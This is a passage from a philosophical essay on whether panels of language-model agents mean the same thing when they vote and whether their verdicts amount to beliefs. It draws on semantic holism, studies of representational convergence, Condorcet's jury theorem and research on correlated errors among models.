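But does new text move everything? Grindrod and colleagues distinguish a word's absolute position from its position relative to other words. Rotating the whole space changes every absolute position and leaves every distance alone. On their view, only the relative positions represent meaning. To see how stable these are, they built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and rebuilt it after adding a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. They then did the same with 143 million words of Wikipedia, adding 21 million words of philosophy. Comparing the words nearest to a given word before and after gives these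 results:

| Word | Text added | Nearest words still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| know | short story | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| glass | short story | 0 of 9 |
| can | philosophy | 10 of 10, with the last two swapped |
| atomism | philosophy | 7 of 10 |

"Glass" occurs only twice in Stein's novel, near chandeliers and prisms, and five times in Hemingway's story, which is set in a café. After the story was added, the neighbours of "glass" were words like "saucer" and "waiter". "Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel, and three more uses barely affected it. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that common words change little when text is added, and that models become more stable as they learn from more text. The result for "atomism" is harder to interpret, because the method they used on Wikipedia starts from random numbers and gives somewhat different results each time, even on the same text.

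Later work on larger models seemed to conflict with this holistic view. Researchers can extract "features" from a model by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the model's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. Many of these units respond to something recognisable. Perhaps "king" gets its meaning in a model from features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, rather than from its relations to "queen" and "prince".

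Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers whether the features that sparse auto-encoders find are building blocks of meaning, and rejects the idea for now. In one sentence of *Moby-Dick*, four features contributed noticeably to "growing", and by far the strongest responded to "grow" and its other forms. That feature already contains nearly the whole meaning of the word, so it is hardly a building block. Larger auto-encoders make the problem worse because they tend to replace general features like *blue* and *square* with specific ones like *blue square*. One study used up to 34 million features, far more than there are words. Grindrod suggests treating features as items in the network of meanings alongside words.

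This requires the features to be countable, but they are directions in a continuous space, so there might seem to be infinitely many. He replies that nothing meaningful should lie between, say, the feature for Helen Keller and the nearby one for Jane Goodall. This intuition about meaning is fairly weak evidence about what a model contains. But his main claim is only that models embody a holistic picture of meaning, which may or may not be the right account of language. So even if he is right about the models, it doesn't follow that two agents with different beliefs mean different things when they vote.

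### The argument from difference

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that if holism were true, hardly any two people would ever mean the same thing by a word. They offer this as a reason to reject holism. Someone who accepts holism could use the same reasoning against panels. The following version applies it to votes, a step that Fodor and Lepore didn't take and that nobody else seems to have published:

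1. What a member means by "reliable" depends on all the inferences it is disposed to make with the word.
2. Any difference in those inferences makes a difference to what the member means.
3. The members of a panel differ in some of those inferences.
4. So no two members mean the same thing by "The trial's result is reliable."
5. Votes can give a verdict its content only if they are votes on the same proposition.
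6. So the members' votes don't give the panel's verdict any content.

If the first two premises are true, disagreement is impossible. The member that votes no on the painkiller trial rejects inferences that the other two accept, so it means something else by the claim and isn't denying what they affirm. In the panel's two-to-one vote, each member would then be judging something different.

The third premise holds for nearly every panel worth running. The 48 identical agents in Savcisens and colleagues' experiment are an exception, but they all give the same answer, so counting their votes achieves nothing.

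The second premise is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if every inference helps to determine a word's meaning, different sets of inferences might determine the same meaning. Similarly, every vote helps to determine a majority verdict, but a panel that votes three to nothing reaches the same verdict as one that votes two to one. To show that any difference in inferences changes the meaning, a holist needs a theory of how use determines meaning, which the standard argument doesn't provide.

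The argument also proves too much, because it applies equally to people. Three doctors on a hospital committee differ in countless inferences about trials, journals and drugs. If the argument is sound, they have never voted on the same question, and neither have the judges on any court. Rupert and others who doubt that groups have minds can accept that committees have no beliefs, but it is much harder to accept that a committee's members can't vote on the same motion. At least one premise must therefore be false of the doctors. A critic might answer that the doctors' words refer to things in a shared world while the agents' words don't. That may be so, but then the panel's problem is a lack of reference, not the differences among its members' webs of belief.

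### Whether similar meanings are enough

Many holists reject the fifth premise. Gilbert Harman and Block have both suggested replacing "same meaning" with degrees of similarity in meaning. Suppose agents A and B each make 100 inferences with "reliable" and share 95 of them. They will draw almost all the same conclusions from a yes vote, so adding their votes together seems harmless.

Counting shared links raises some difficulties. If B and a third agent, C, each share 95 links with A, they might share only 90 with each other. Small differences can also accumulate. If each update of a model replaces five of the original links, none may be left after 20 updates, though every version closely resembles the one before. Some links also seem to matter more than others. Two agents that differ over whether a repeat would probably agree are further apart than two that differ over which journals publish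 reliable work. Block concedes that nobody has specified what the dimensions of similarity are or how they relate to one another.

Fodor and Lepore have a more basic objection. Similarity between two webs of inferences seems to presuppose that something in them is identical. A and B both infer "a repeat would probably agree" from "reliable", but this counts as a shared link only if they mean the same by "repeat". They also differ in the inferences they make with "repeat", so if holism is true, they strictly share none of their 100 links.

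Grindrod and colleagues think they can measure similarity without this assumption. They compare the lists of words nearest to "reliable" in two models, matching words only by their spelling. This works even when the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions. It answers the charge of circularity, but matching lists may not be enough. Suppose one agent uses "reliable", "robust", "sound" and "trustworthy" for trials with good methods, and another uses all four for trials with tidy reports. The four words could be close neighbours in both agents, although the agents would be voting on different things.

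Grindrod and colleagues offer two answers to the question of how similar two meanings have to be. The first is that communication may succeed to a greater or lesser degree, and we speak of failure only when we notice it. For example, you tell your host that you like peas, and they serve marrowfat peas, which you don't like. The second is that researchers could find the threshold by observing when speakers complain of misunderstanding each other. Neither answer helps much with the painkiller panel, whose members vote separately and cannot complain. Engineers would have to look for misunderstandings themselves, for example by giving both agents an untidy report of a sound trial.

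### Narrow content and shared reference

Reference might be the identical element that Fodor and Lepore ask for. Block has defended "two-factor" theories, on which meaning has a holistic internal part and a referential part that isn't holistic. The internal part is narrow content, which two people share if they are exactly alike inside, whatever their surroundings. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and their duplicate there share a narrow content for "water", but their words refer to different liquids.

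On this view, the panel members' narrow contents for "reliable" may all differ while the word refers to one property in all their votes. The votes would then be on the same proposition in the sense that matters for truth. We could also say that A and B share a link when its words refer to the same things for both of them, which gives the figure of 95 a clear meaning. But we would need an account of how members' words refer to anything, whether through causes and functions or through convention and the outside world. Fodor and Lepore also ask what holds narrow content and reference together, and why a word couldn't have the narrow content of "water" and refer to the number four. A less exotic version of the question, for the panel, is whether "reliable" could have all its usual inferences and still refer to tidy reports.

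Narrow content changes easily. Block describes twins who grow up in different communities, where "grug" means beer in one and whisky in the other. At ten they know nothing that distinguishes the two drinks, so they share a narrow content for "grug". By twelve each has learned what the local word refers to, and their narrow contents differ. Copies of one model with identical contexts are exact duplicates, which human twins could not be, and they begin to diverge when the software gives them different documents.

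### Counting only some of the links

Molecularism answers the argument from difference more directly. Suppose a panel has adopted a definition of "reliable" that says a repeat would probably find an effect in the same direction, and the word gets its meaning only from that definition. The panel's members can then disagree about journals, drop-outs and the trial itself and still vote on the same claim. The panel's designers can also choose which links count towards a word's meaning, which is harder to do in a natural language. But the members could still disagree about what counts as a repeat.

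David Lewis proposed a more flexible version that requires a thinker to accept only *most* of the relevant inferences. For "reliable", these might be that a repeat would probably give the same result, that chance doesn't explain the result, and that no flaw in the design explains it. A member means "reliable" if it accepts at least two. Members that accept different pairs still share one inference and can disagree about the others. Block warns that several meanings are more likely to fit a looser definition.

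According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Akeel Bilgrami holds that the links between beliefs that matter to meaning vary with the situation. If someone offers you sugar for your coffee, it matters that you both believe sugar is sweet, but not what either of you believes about sugar cane. A panel's prompt could likewise make only a few links relevant. However, the members disagree about the claim they are voting on, so Bilgrami has to exclude that claim from the links that fix its meaning. The encyclopedia's objection is that the resulting content is less useful for explaining behaviour, because what people do in a dispute depends partly on their views about the disputed point.

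### Ludwig's argument that extreme holism contradicts itself

Ludwig thinks that the strongest form of holism about thoughts is incoherent. His argument runs:

1. According to extreme holism, a thinker has many beliefs, and the content of each depends on the content of every other.
2. So the thinker couldn't have any one of these beliefs without having all the rest.
3. Two beliefs are distinct only if it is possible to have one of them without the other.
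4. So the thinker has only one belief, which contradicts the first step.

The third step allows for some beliefs to depend on others. Perhaps nobody can believe that something is a giraffe without believing that something is an animal. These are still two beliefs, because a person can have the second without the first.

A holist could reply that we can count beliefs in some other way, as we count the nodes in a network. The recording panel, for example, stores its entries for trials 17 and 18 as two rows in a database. Ludwig answers that whether marks belong to one symbol or two depends on the interests of whoever classifies them. The engineers arranged the storage in two rows, but they could have stored both verdicts in one. A holist could also attack the third step by pointing out that a magnet has two poles, though neither can exist without the other. But the poles are in different places,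 and Ludwig thinks that only content distinguishes one belief from another. He also considers the reply that beliefs differ because they relate us to different propositions. He objects that we ordinarily tell propositions apart by asking whether someone could believe one without the other.

If Ludwig is right, extreme holism can't support the argument from difference. He doubts that anyone has seriously held so strong a view. His objection doesn't affect molecularism, and it leaves open the weaker claim that nobody can have one contentful belief without having many.

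### What an agent's web consists of

Whether two members have different webs depends on what a member's web is. If it is the model's weights, a panel of three copies of a model would have a single web, and the third premise of the argument from difference would be false. But weights alone don't produce inferences. What an agent concludes from "reliable" also depends on its context. An agent told to look for grounds to reject a result will draw different conclusions than one told to check the statistics.

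*Noosemia* (2025) gives the opposite answer. It defines "LLM semantic holism" as the dependence of each token's meaning on its relations to all the other tokens in the active context. Transformers, the usual design for language models, do compute a different list of numbers for "reliable" in each text. Grindrod suggests that in a sentence about a child's toy lion, the model might reduce whatever represents *dangerous* in the numbers for "lion" and add something for *cuddly*.

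If every change in context changed what agents' words meant, though, they couldn't reason. An agent adds to its context with every token it writes, so by the time it concluded that the result was reliable, "reliable" would no longer mean what it meant in the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for people, who could never validly infer anything new if each new belief changed the meaning of their premises. This is a good reason not to count every difference in context as a difference in meaning.

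A more plausible view is that the web belongs to the running instance and comes from the weights and context together. The weights presumably supply most of it, because a trial report and a page of instructions add little to what a model has learned from its training text. Copies of one model would then have different but very similar webs. We would need to measure how much the webs of different models have in common. Grindrod and colleagues found that common words remain stable when a model learns from more text, which is encouraging, but they rebuilt their models each time and didn't vary the context of a finished one.

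### The argument from thinness

A panel may have a problem even if its members mean exactly the same thing, because its own web is so small. The philosopher Arto Laitinen published an argument of this kind about human groups in 2014, under the name "the problem of the first belief". If a group forms its beliefs one at a time by a procedure and doesn't inherit its members' beliefs, it must at some point have exactly one. Holists think that a single belief with no others around it has no content. The version below extends his argument from the first belief to the first few and applies it to panels:

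1. A belief has content of its own only if the believer has many other beliefs connected with it.
2. A panel's beliefs are just the verdicts it has reached.
3. The painkiller panel has reached only a few verdicts.
4. So its verdicts have no content of their own.

The first premise is about how many beliefs a thinker must have. It doesn't follow from the claim that each belief's content depends on all the others, which Ludwig points out is a separate idea. Fodor rejected both ideas and thought a mind could have just one belief.

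There is still good reason to think that small webs are a problem, because they fit too many interpretations. Suppose a panel accepts that the trial was randomised, that it is reliable if it was randomised, and that it is reliable. The pattern would be the same if the three verdicts meant that the trial was cheap, that it was short if it was cheap, and that it was short. These links alone don't favour one reading over the other. But links between verdicts may not be the only thing that determines their content. If the tuned panel's verdict has the function of tracking soundness, it has that function from its first case after tuning. So the first premise is true only if a belief's content comes entirely from its links to other beliefs.

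The second premise sets a standard that people don't meet either. Most people believe that squirrels aren't buildings, though they have never considered it. If being disposed to accept a claim counts as believing it, a panel has a huge number of beliefs, because its members would vote on any claim the software sent. Interpretationists can accept this, but someone who thinks that beliefs must be stored somewhere in the system will not. The panel's possible verdicts might also contradict one another, as the majority verdicts on the second trial did.

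The third premise may stop being true once the panel has been running for a while, but even a long record can have few links between its entries. Ten thousand entries of the form "trial 17: reliable" hardly form a web, because no entry supports or excludes any other. A record with 50 entries could have far more structure if it also contained the grounds for each verdict, the treatment advice that relies on it and the evidence that would overturn it. Designers who want a panel's verdicts to have content of their own should therefore care more about the links between entries than about their number.

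### Borrowing the members' web

A new jury delivers only one verdict, but nobody thinks that makes "guilty" meaningless. The jurors know what the word means, and the jury seems to get the meaning from them. Pettit similarly says that a group's judgments get their definite content from the words its members use. Could the judgments of a panel of language-model agents get their content from its members' web of beliefs in the same way?

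The panel should not borrow its members' whole web, because then the dress-code committee and the telephone committee, which have the same members, would believe all the same things. It is also unclear which web the panel would get when its members' webs differ. In the earlier example, A, B and C are certain to share only 90 links, and a web made of the links most members accept might be inconsistent.

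The most attractive solution to the problem of thin webs is that the panel's words mean what its members mean by them, and the panel forms its own opinions by voting. We naturally think of juries this way. But this solution is hard for holists to accept, even though their view causes the problem. They think that all of a member's beliefs help to fix what its words mean, so the panel can't take on its members' meanings without also taking on their beliefs. The solution works only if some links between beliefs fix meaning and others don't, as molecularists believe, or if the panel takes only the reference of words from its members.

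If the panel can borrow meanings after all, its verdicts have inherited content, but they can still be the panel's own beliefs. Bert took the word "arthritis" from other people, but his mistaken belief was his own because it affected what he later said and did. The counting panel's verdicts have no comparable effect on the panel, but the recording panel's entries guide its later steps.

The recording panel may still need a member to work out what an entry implies. A human committee, too, can explain its findings only through its members. If this dependence shows that the panel doesn't understand its own record, it also shows that committees don't understand their findings.

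Borrowing makes a panel's record fragile. When engineers replace the members with a newer model, the old entries remain, but agents with a different web now interpret them. An entry that once implied that a repeat would probably find an effect of the same size might now, with the same wording, imply only an effect in the same direction. Engineers can limit this by storing the definition of "reliable" and the grounds with each verdict, so that the new members have to interpret the word in light of what the old ones wrote.

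## What shared training data does to meaning and to evidence

When engineers replace a panel's members with a newer model, the old entries probably keep most of their meaning, because the new model learned from much of the same text as the old one. But shared training data also makes the members' agreement weaker evidence for a claim. If three agents learned "reliable" from the same journals and textbooks, they probably mean the same thing by it, but they may also have picked up the same misconceptions about trials, so a second or third vote is less likely to add evidence.

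Both effects are strongest for copies of one model, which share all their weights. Separate models often differ in design and owner as well as in weights, but their developers train them on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code. Whether such models come to represent things alike is an empirical question still in dispute.

### Whether separately trained models represent things alike

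In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI models represent data in increasingly similar ways as they get larger, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Much of the evidence from Huh and colleagues came from testing whether different models represent the same items as similar. Given 1,000 captioned pictures, a vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. By these lists, each picture has ten nearest neighbours among the other pictures, and its caption has ten among the other captions. If four of the neighbouring captions belong to neighbouring pictures, the overlap for that pair is 0.4. Two unrelated models would average 10/999, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found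 that the overlap grew as models became more capable.

Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items rather than just the nearest ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size alone can inflate these scores. Models that represent items with longer lists of numbers look more alike even when they are unrelated. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match, which for models with 32 and 24 layers is the highest of 768 scores. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in whole patterns largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on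 how far apart those neighbours were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, it changed the trend of whole-pattern similarity with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict such a drop from each model's features, without comparing models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that whether whole patterns converge remains an open question.

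They make a similar point about a study by Koepke and colleagues, in which the overlap of neighbours collapsed on larger sets of items. The ten nearest items out of a million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so the larger test requires finer agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defends a third position, that models come to share relations among items but not distances. Part of its case uses the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared were links to an item's nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the earlier evidence.

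Some of the similarity between models comes from their common design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Models with random weights scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. The random-weight models had learned nothing, so their similarity can't come from a shared picture of the world. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input and less alike in how they got from the input to an answer. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

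The agreement about neighbours is the most secure of these results. It is also the most relevant to holism, because Grindrod and colleagues compare meanings across models by comparing lists of nearest words. If those lists are similar for "reliable", a holist who accepts degrees of similarity has some reason to think that the members' votes concern nearly the same claim. This weakens the argument from difference. However, much of the evidence comes from pictures and captions, and it may not extend to the reliability of a trial, which a picture can't show.

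### What similar geometry shows about content

*The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that methods of this kind can show that two systems organise information similarly but not what either system represents. Suppose two models both place unsound trials from famous journals close to sound trials. Their geometry would match, but that wouldn't tell us whether "reliable" means "sound" or "sound or in a famous journal" in either model. To find out, we would need to know the state's function and how later steps use it.

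This is a good objection to the claim that aligned models must have found the structure of reality. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a panel's members mean the *same* thing, whatever that is. Votes can be added up only if they are about the same claim, and they can be even if both members of a two-member panel mean "sound or in a famous journal". Engineers who found that the members matched would still have to work out which claim the panel had voted on.

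Similar internal geometry alone doesn't guarantee shared meaning. A person on Earth and their duplicate on Putnam's Twin Earth organise their thoughts about "water" identically but refer to different liquids. Panel members rarely differ in this way, because they learned the word from the same community of writers. On a causal-historical account of reference, that common source would give their words the same reference even if their internal geometry differed somewhat. Shared training therefore supports shared meaning through both similar internal organisation and a common history, and a philosopher who distrusts one can rely on the other.

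It is still hard to tell whether members disagree about one property or vote on two when they organise trials in the same way but set different thresholds for reliability. One might call a trial reliable even if 15% of the patients drop out, and another only if fewer than 10% do, although their geometry could be almost identical. If each would accept correction from the same definition, it seems better to say that they disagree about one property.

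### What independent votes are worth

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives mathematical form to the hope that agreement adds evidence. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for odd-numbered groups that choose between two answers. If the voters are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1. Voters are independent in this sense if, once we fix which answer is true, knowing one member's vote doesn't help us predict another's.

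For n members who are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n, and k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n. With five members who are each right 80% of the time, we add the chances that three, four and five are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942.

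If five members vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. If they always vote alike, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that majority voting reduces accuracy when independent members are each wrong more often than right. If five such members are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

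These figures are averages over all possible votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right once the vote is known as 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵈ), where q = 1 − p and d is the margin. If each member is right 80% of the time, a vote of three to nothing has a 98.5% chance of being right. But the painkiller panel voted two to one, a margin of one, so even with independent members its verdict would have an 80% chance of being right, the same as a single vote.

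A simple formula describes what happens when members' errors are correlated. Write 1 when a member is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for members who always err together. If each member's errors have variance v, the share of wrong votes among n members has variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The share among m independent members would have variance v/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of voters:

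m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding members hardly helps, because the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3 here. An approximation from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) implies that if each of these hundred members were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. If the members were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong.

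The effective number can still overstate a panel's reliability, because it measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, not whether the panel goes wrong on one particular kind of case. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when members share a source of error, the majority's error rate in a very large group approaches the probability that the shared source leaves each member with less than an even chance of being right. Suppose members are right 85% of the time on ordinary trials but only 35% of the time on the tenth of trials whose reports are misleading. On average they are right 80% of the time. A huge panel would be right about every ordinary trial and wrong about every misleading one, so it would be right 90% of the time. The correlation here is about 0.14, so the formula counts the huge panel as seven independent voters, who would be right almost 97% of the time.

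### What a group should conclude from its members' opinions

In *Bayesian group belief* (2010), Franz Dietrich asks what a group should believe if we model it as a single agent that updates its beliefs on evidence according to probability theory. The group should combine the evidence behind its members' current opinions, so those opinions alone don't determine the answer.

Suppose all three members of a panel began at even odds and each is now 80% confident that a trial is reliable. Odds of 1 to 1 have become 4 to 1, so each member's evidence favours reliability by a factor of four. If they have separate evidence, the factors multiply:

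1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64,

which gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If all three have the same evidence, the factor of four counts once and the group should be 80% confident. If two members share their evidence and the third has its own, the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%.

This method can make a group far less confident than any of its members. Suppose three members each began 90% confident and dropped to 70% on separate evidence. Averaging their opinions gives 70%. But each has found something that counts against the trial, and combining all three findings should lower the group's confidence to about 14%. If they had begun at 70% and learned nothing, it should stay at 70%. Dietrich accepts that a group needn't adopt a degree of belief that all its members share.

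The painkiller panel is nearer to the case of shared evidence, since every member receives the same report. But the members look for different flaws, so they may rely on different parts of it. Even three readings of the same page can be better evidence than one if readers sometimes misread a number. The right figure for three yes votes is therefore between 80% and 98.5%, and engineers can find it only by checking how often such panels have been right. Dietrich's model describes what a group ought to believe if it is an agent, but it gives no reason to think that a particular panel is one.

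### How often models make the same mistakes

Two models that are usually right will often agree for that reason alone, so researchers look at their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models in the first set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In the second set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and designs.

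Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that removes agreement due to accuracy. Its basic form is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, the score is the excess over chance (0.09) divided by the largest possible excess (0.18), or 0.5. The full measure also depends on which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. The study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

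Neither study varied the training data, so they don't prove that shared data causes shared mistakes. Some questions have a wrong answer that would tempt people too. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for the same answer, which might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective voters to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. On the 319 items where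 all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent voters who all agreed would almost never be wrong.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within the same company and 0.39 across companies, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason first lowered the effective number of voters to 1.9. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 voters on tasks of this kind. That comparison may favour people, because an answer counts as right if it agrees with most of the labellers. But the models did no better on a task with definite answers, where they counted as 2.0 voters.

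### When more votes help

Copies of one model can still improve on a single answer. The main experiments in *Debate or Vote* used five copies of the same model, and most of the benefit credited to debate came from voting. The table below includes some of the paper's separate results, along with two panels of different models. The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

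| Panel and task | Single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81% (average) | 99% |
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, medical questions | 79% (average) | 79% |
| Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 74% (average) | 82% |
| Nine different models, relations between sentences | 72% (best) | 72% |
| Fifteen different models, Colombian law | 91% (best) | 84% |

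The last two rows set a higher standard, because a designer doesn't always know in advance which model is best. Still, at least one of the fifteen models answered 98% of the legal questions correctly, and the majority vote didn't select those answers.

A plausible explanation for the difference between arithmetic and the first set of medical answers is that voting removes slips but not misconceptions. A model that usually adds correctly will make different slips on different runs, which the majority will outvote. A model that has learned something false about a drug will tend to repeat it on every run. The theory in *Debate or Vote* fits this explanation. It assigns the copies one set of weights over the possible answers, say 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that each copy is right 60% of the time. With enough copies, the answer with the most weight almost certainly wins,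 whether it is right or wrong.

Talking doesn't help on average in this model. Suppose a copy sees five answers, including its own, and adds each to its weights. On average three are right, so its weights for the right and wrong answers go from 6 and 4 to 9 and 6, and the right answer still has 60% of the total.

*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared the variety that comes from sampling temperature with the variety that comes from using different models. Three models estimated people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs, with 100 items of each kind. For the people and the objects, each model answered each question 15 times at each of five temperatures, for a total of 225 answers per photograph. The variety from temperature gave no significant benefit. Taking the median estimate of three different models at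 temperature zero helped, and beat 68% of the individual guesses on average.

This seems to conflict with Kohli's result that different models add little, but the kind of question may explain the difference. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so the middle estimate was closer to the truth than any model's own. Errors on a yes-or-no question can't offset each other this way, because every wrong answer is the same.

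Copies of one model can also be useful when they receive different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to sort speakers at city council meetings into members of the public and others. Three versions received different examples or different stretches of the recording, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single version.

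When every member sees the same misleading material, voting offers little protection. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours about six public events. The models read posts that were individually true and suggested a rumour without establishing it. Five runs of the same model then voted, and the majority accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another agent that reviewed the posts and all five reports still accepted between 58% and 70%. In such a case, five yes votes provide little more evidence for a rumour than one would.

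### The case for diverse groups

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries will come from diverse groups of AI agents and not from one extremely capable agent. They draw on research about scientific communities, and claim three advantages for diversity:

- A diverse group explores more possible solutions, because one member can make progress where another's method stalls.
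- It is slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers, and a few dissenters kept alive the correct idea that bacteria cause them.
- Some members can be careful while others are adventurous, which is hard for one researcher to combine.

Singer and Garzino Demo think these advantages come from the structure of hard problems and so apply to machines as much as to people. That may be right, but the advantages belong mostly to groups that search for ideas, and a panel that votes yes or no on a claim someone else has written searches very little. If it counts votes immediately, it may also silence the dissenter who would have found the bacteria. Singer and Garzino Demo say that current multi-agent systems fall short of the diversity they have in mind, and the studies of shared errors suggest that using models from several companies won't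 supply it.

A panel can be diverse enough to have independent evidence and still vote on one claim, because not every difference between members changes what they mean. A designer can give all three members the same definition of "reliable", which is the meaning that matters for the vote, and then give them separate evidence: one gets the trial's registration, another the raw data and the third an attempt to repeat the trial.

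### One believer sampled many times

If all of a panel's members are copies of the same model, is there a group that might believe something, or only one believer that the software queries repeatedly?

If a doctor forgets each conversation as soon as it ends, and a nurse asks her three times whether a trial is reliable, she may answer yes, yes and no. The nurse has then learned something about how firmly one doctor holds an opinion, rather than how a committee voted. Copies of a model seem very similar to this doctor. In the theory behind *Debate or Vote*, the copies' answers are draws from a single set of weights, so a tally of votes estimates how likely the model is to say yes. On this view, a unanimous panel of 48 copies shows only that the model almost always gives that answer.

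The comparison is less convincing when the copies have different contexts. If one copy is given a trial's retraction notice and another is not, the first may have a reason to reject the trial that the second lacks. Identical twins who grow up together and then read different newspapers are two believers, however similar their brains. Shared training explains why two copies respond alike to the same text, as shared schooling does for two doctors, but it does not make two believers into one.

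Someone who thinks the copies are a single believer could reply that the doctor's answers also depend on what she has just read, and that she is still one person if she reads the notice on Tuesday and has forgotten it by Wednesday. But her body and her continuing life connect the two days, and two running copies have no such connection. They can work at the same time, and neither uses anything the other has processed. If running instances are the believers, as Beckmann and Butlin's arguments suggest, then copies are separate believers, provided they believe anything.

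So the answer depends partly on what in a language model holds the beliefs and on how the panel works. When the copies have the same context and differ only by chance, it is more informative to describe them as one disposition sampled several times, even if each run briefly has its own belief. *Wisdom of the Machines* treats every call to a model as an independent agent, which is convenient for experiments but makes such a panel look more like a crowd than it is. When the copies have different documents and tasks, it is more natural to treat them as several believers, though they share many tendencies.

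Neither answer rules out a corporate belief. On the functional account, a group needs the right organisation, but its parts can all be alike. A recording panel made entirely of copies could store verdicts, correct them when a retraction notice arrives and act on them. The only believer might then be the panel rather than the model. To support that description, engineers would have to find effects in the panel that a single copy doesn't produce.

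### Why poor evidence leaves belief and content in place

Having only 2.2 effective voters weakens a panel's grounds for what it reports, but doesn't show that the panel doesn't believe it. Five friends who all heard a rumour from the same stranger have the evidence of one witness, but each may sincerely believe the rumour and act on it. A jury deceived by a forged letter still believes the defendant is guilty. If the panels in the rumour study believed nothing, it must be for some other reason, such as their verdicts having no later use.

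A belief can also have content when the evidence for it is bad. We can call an accepted rumour unsupported only because we know what it means. Similarly, researchers who report that two models made the same mistake must assume that both were answering the same question and that the chosen option meant the same for each. So anyone who cites studies of correlated errors to challenge a panel's evidence has already assumed a good deal about the meanings its members share.

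This defence has limits. The coin-tossing doctors had no belief because nothing about the trial affected their verdict, and the same would be true of a panel whose votes never changed with the evidence. Correlated members may still respond to evidence well, but in the same way as each other. A shared error with a regular pattern is harder to deal with. If every available model approved unsound trials from famous journals, the disjunction problem would return, and more votes from similar models couldn't solve it. It would help to show the members that such a trial has failed to replicate. If they withdraw their votes, they were probably voting on reliability but getting it wrong. If they still call the trial reliable, they may never have been voting on reliability.

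## Tests for belief at the level of the group

The members of a panel may withdraw their votes when a trial fails to replicate, but this doesn't show that the panel itself believes anything, since a mere vote count would change too.

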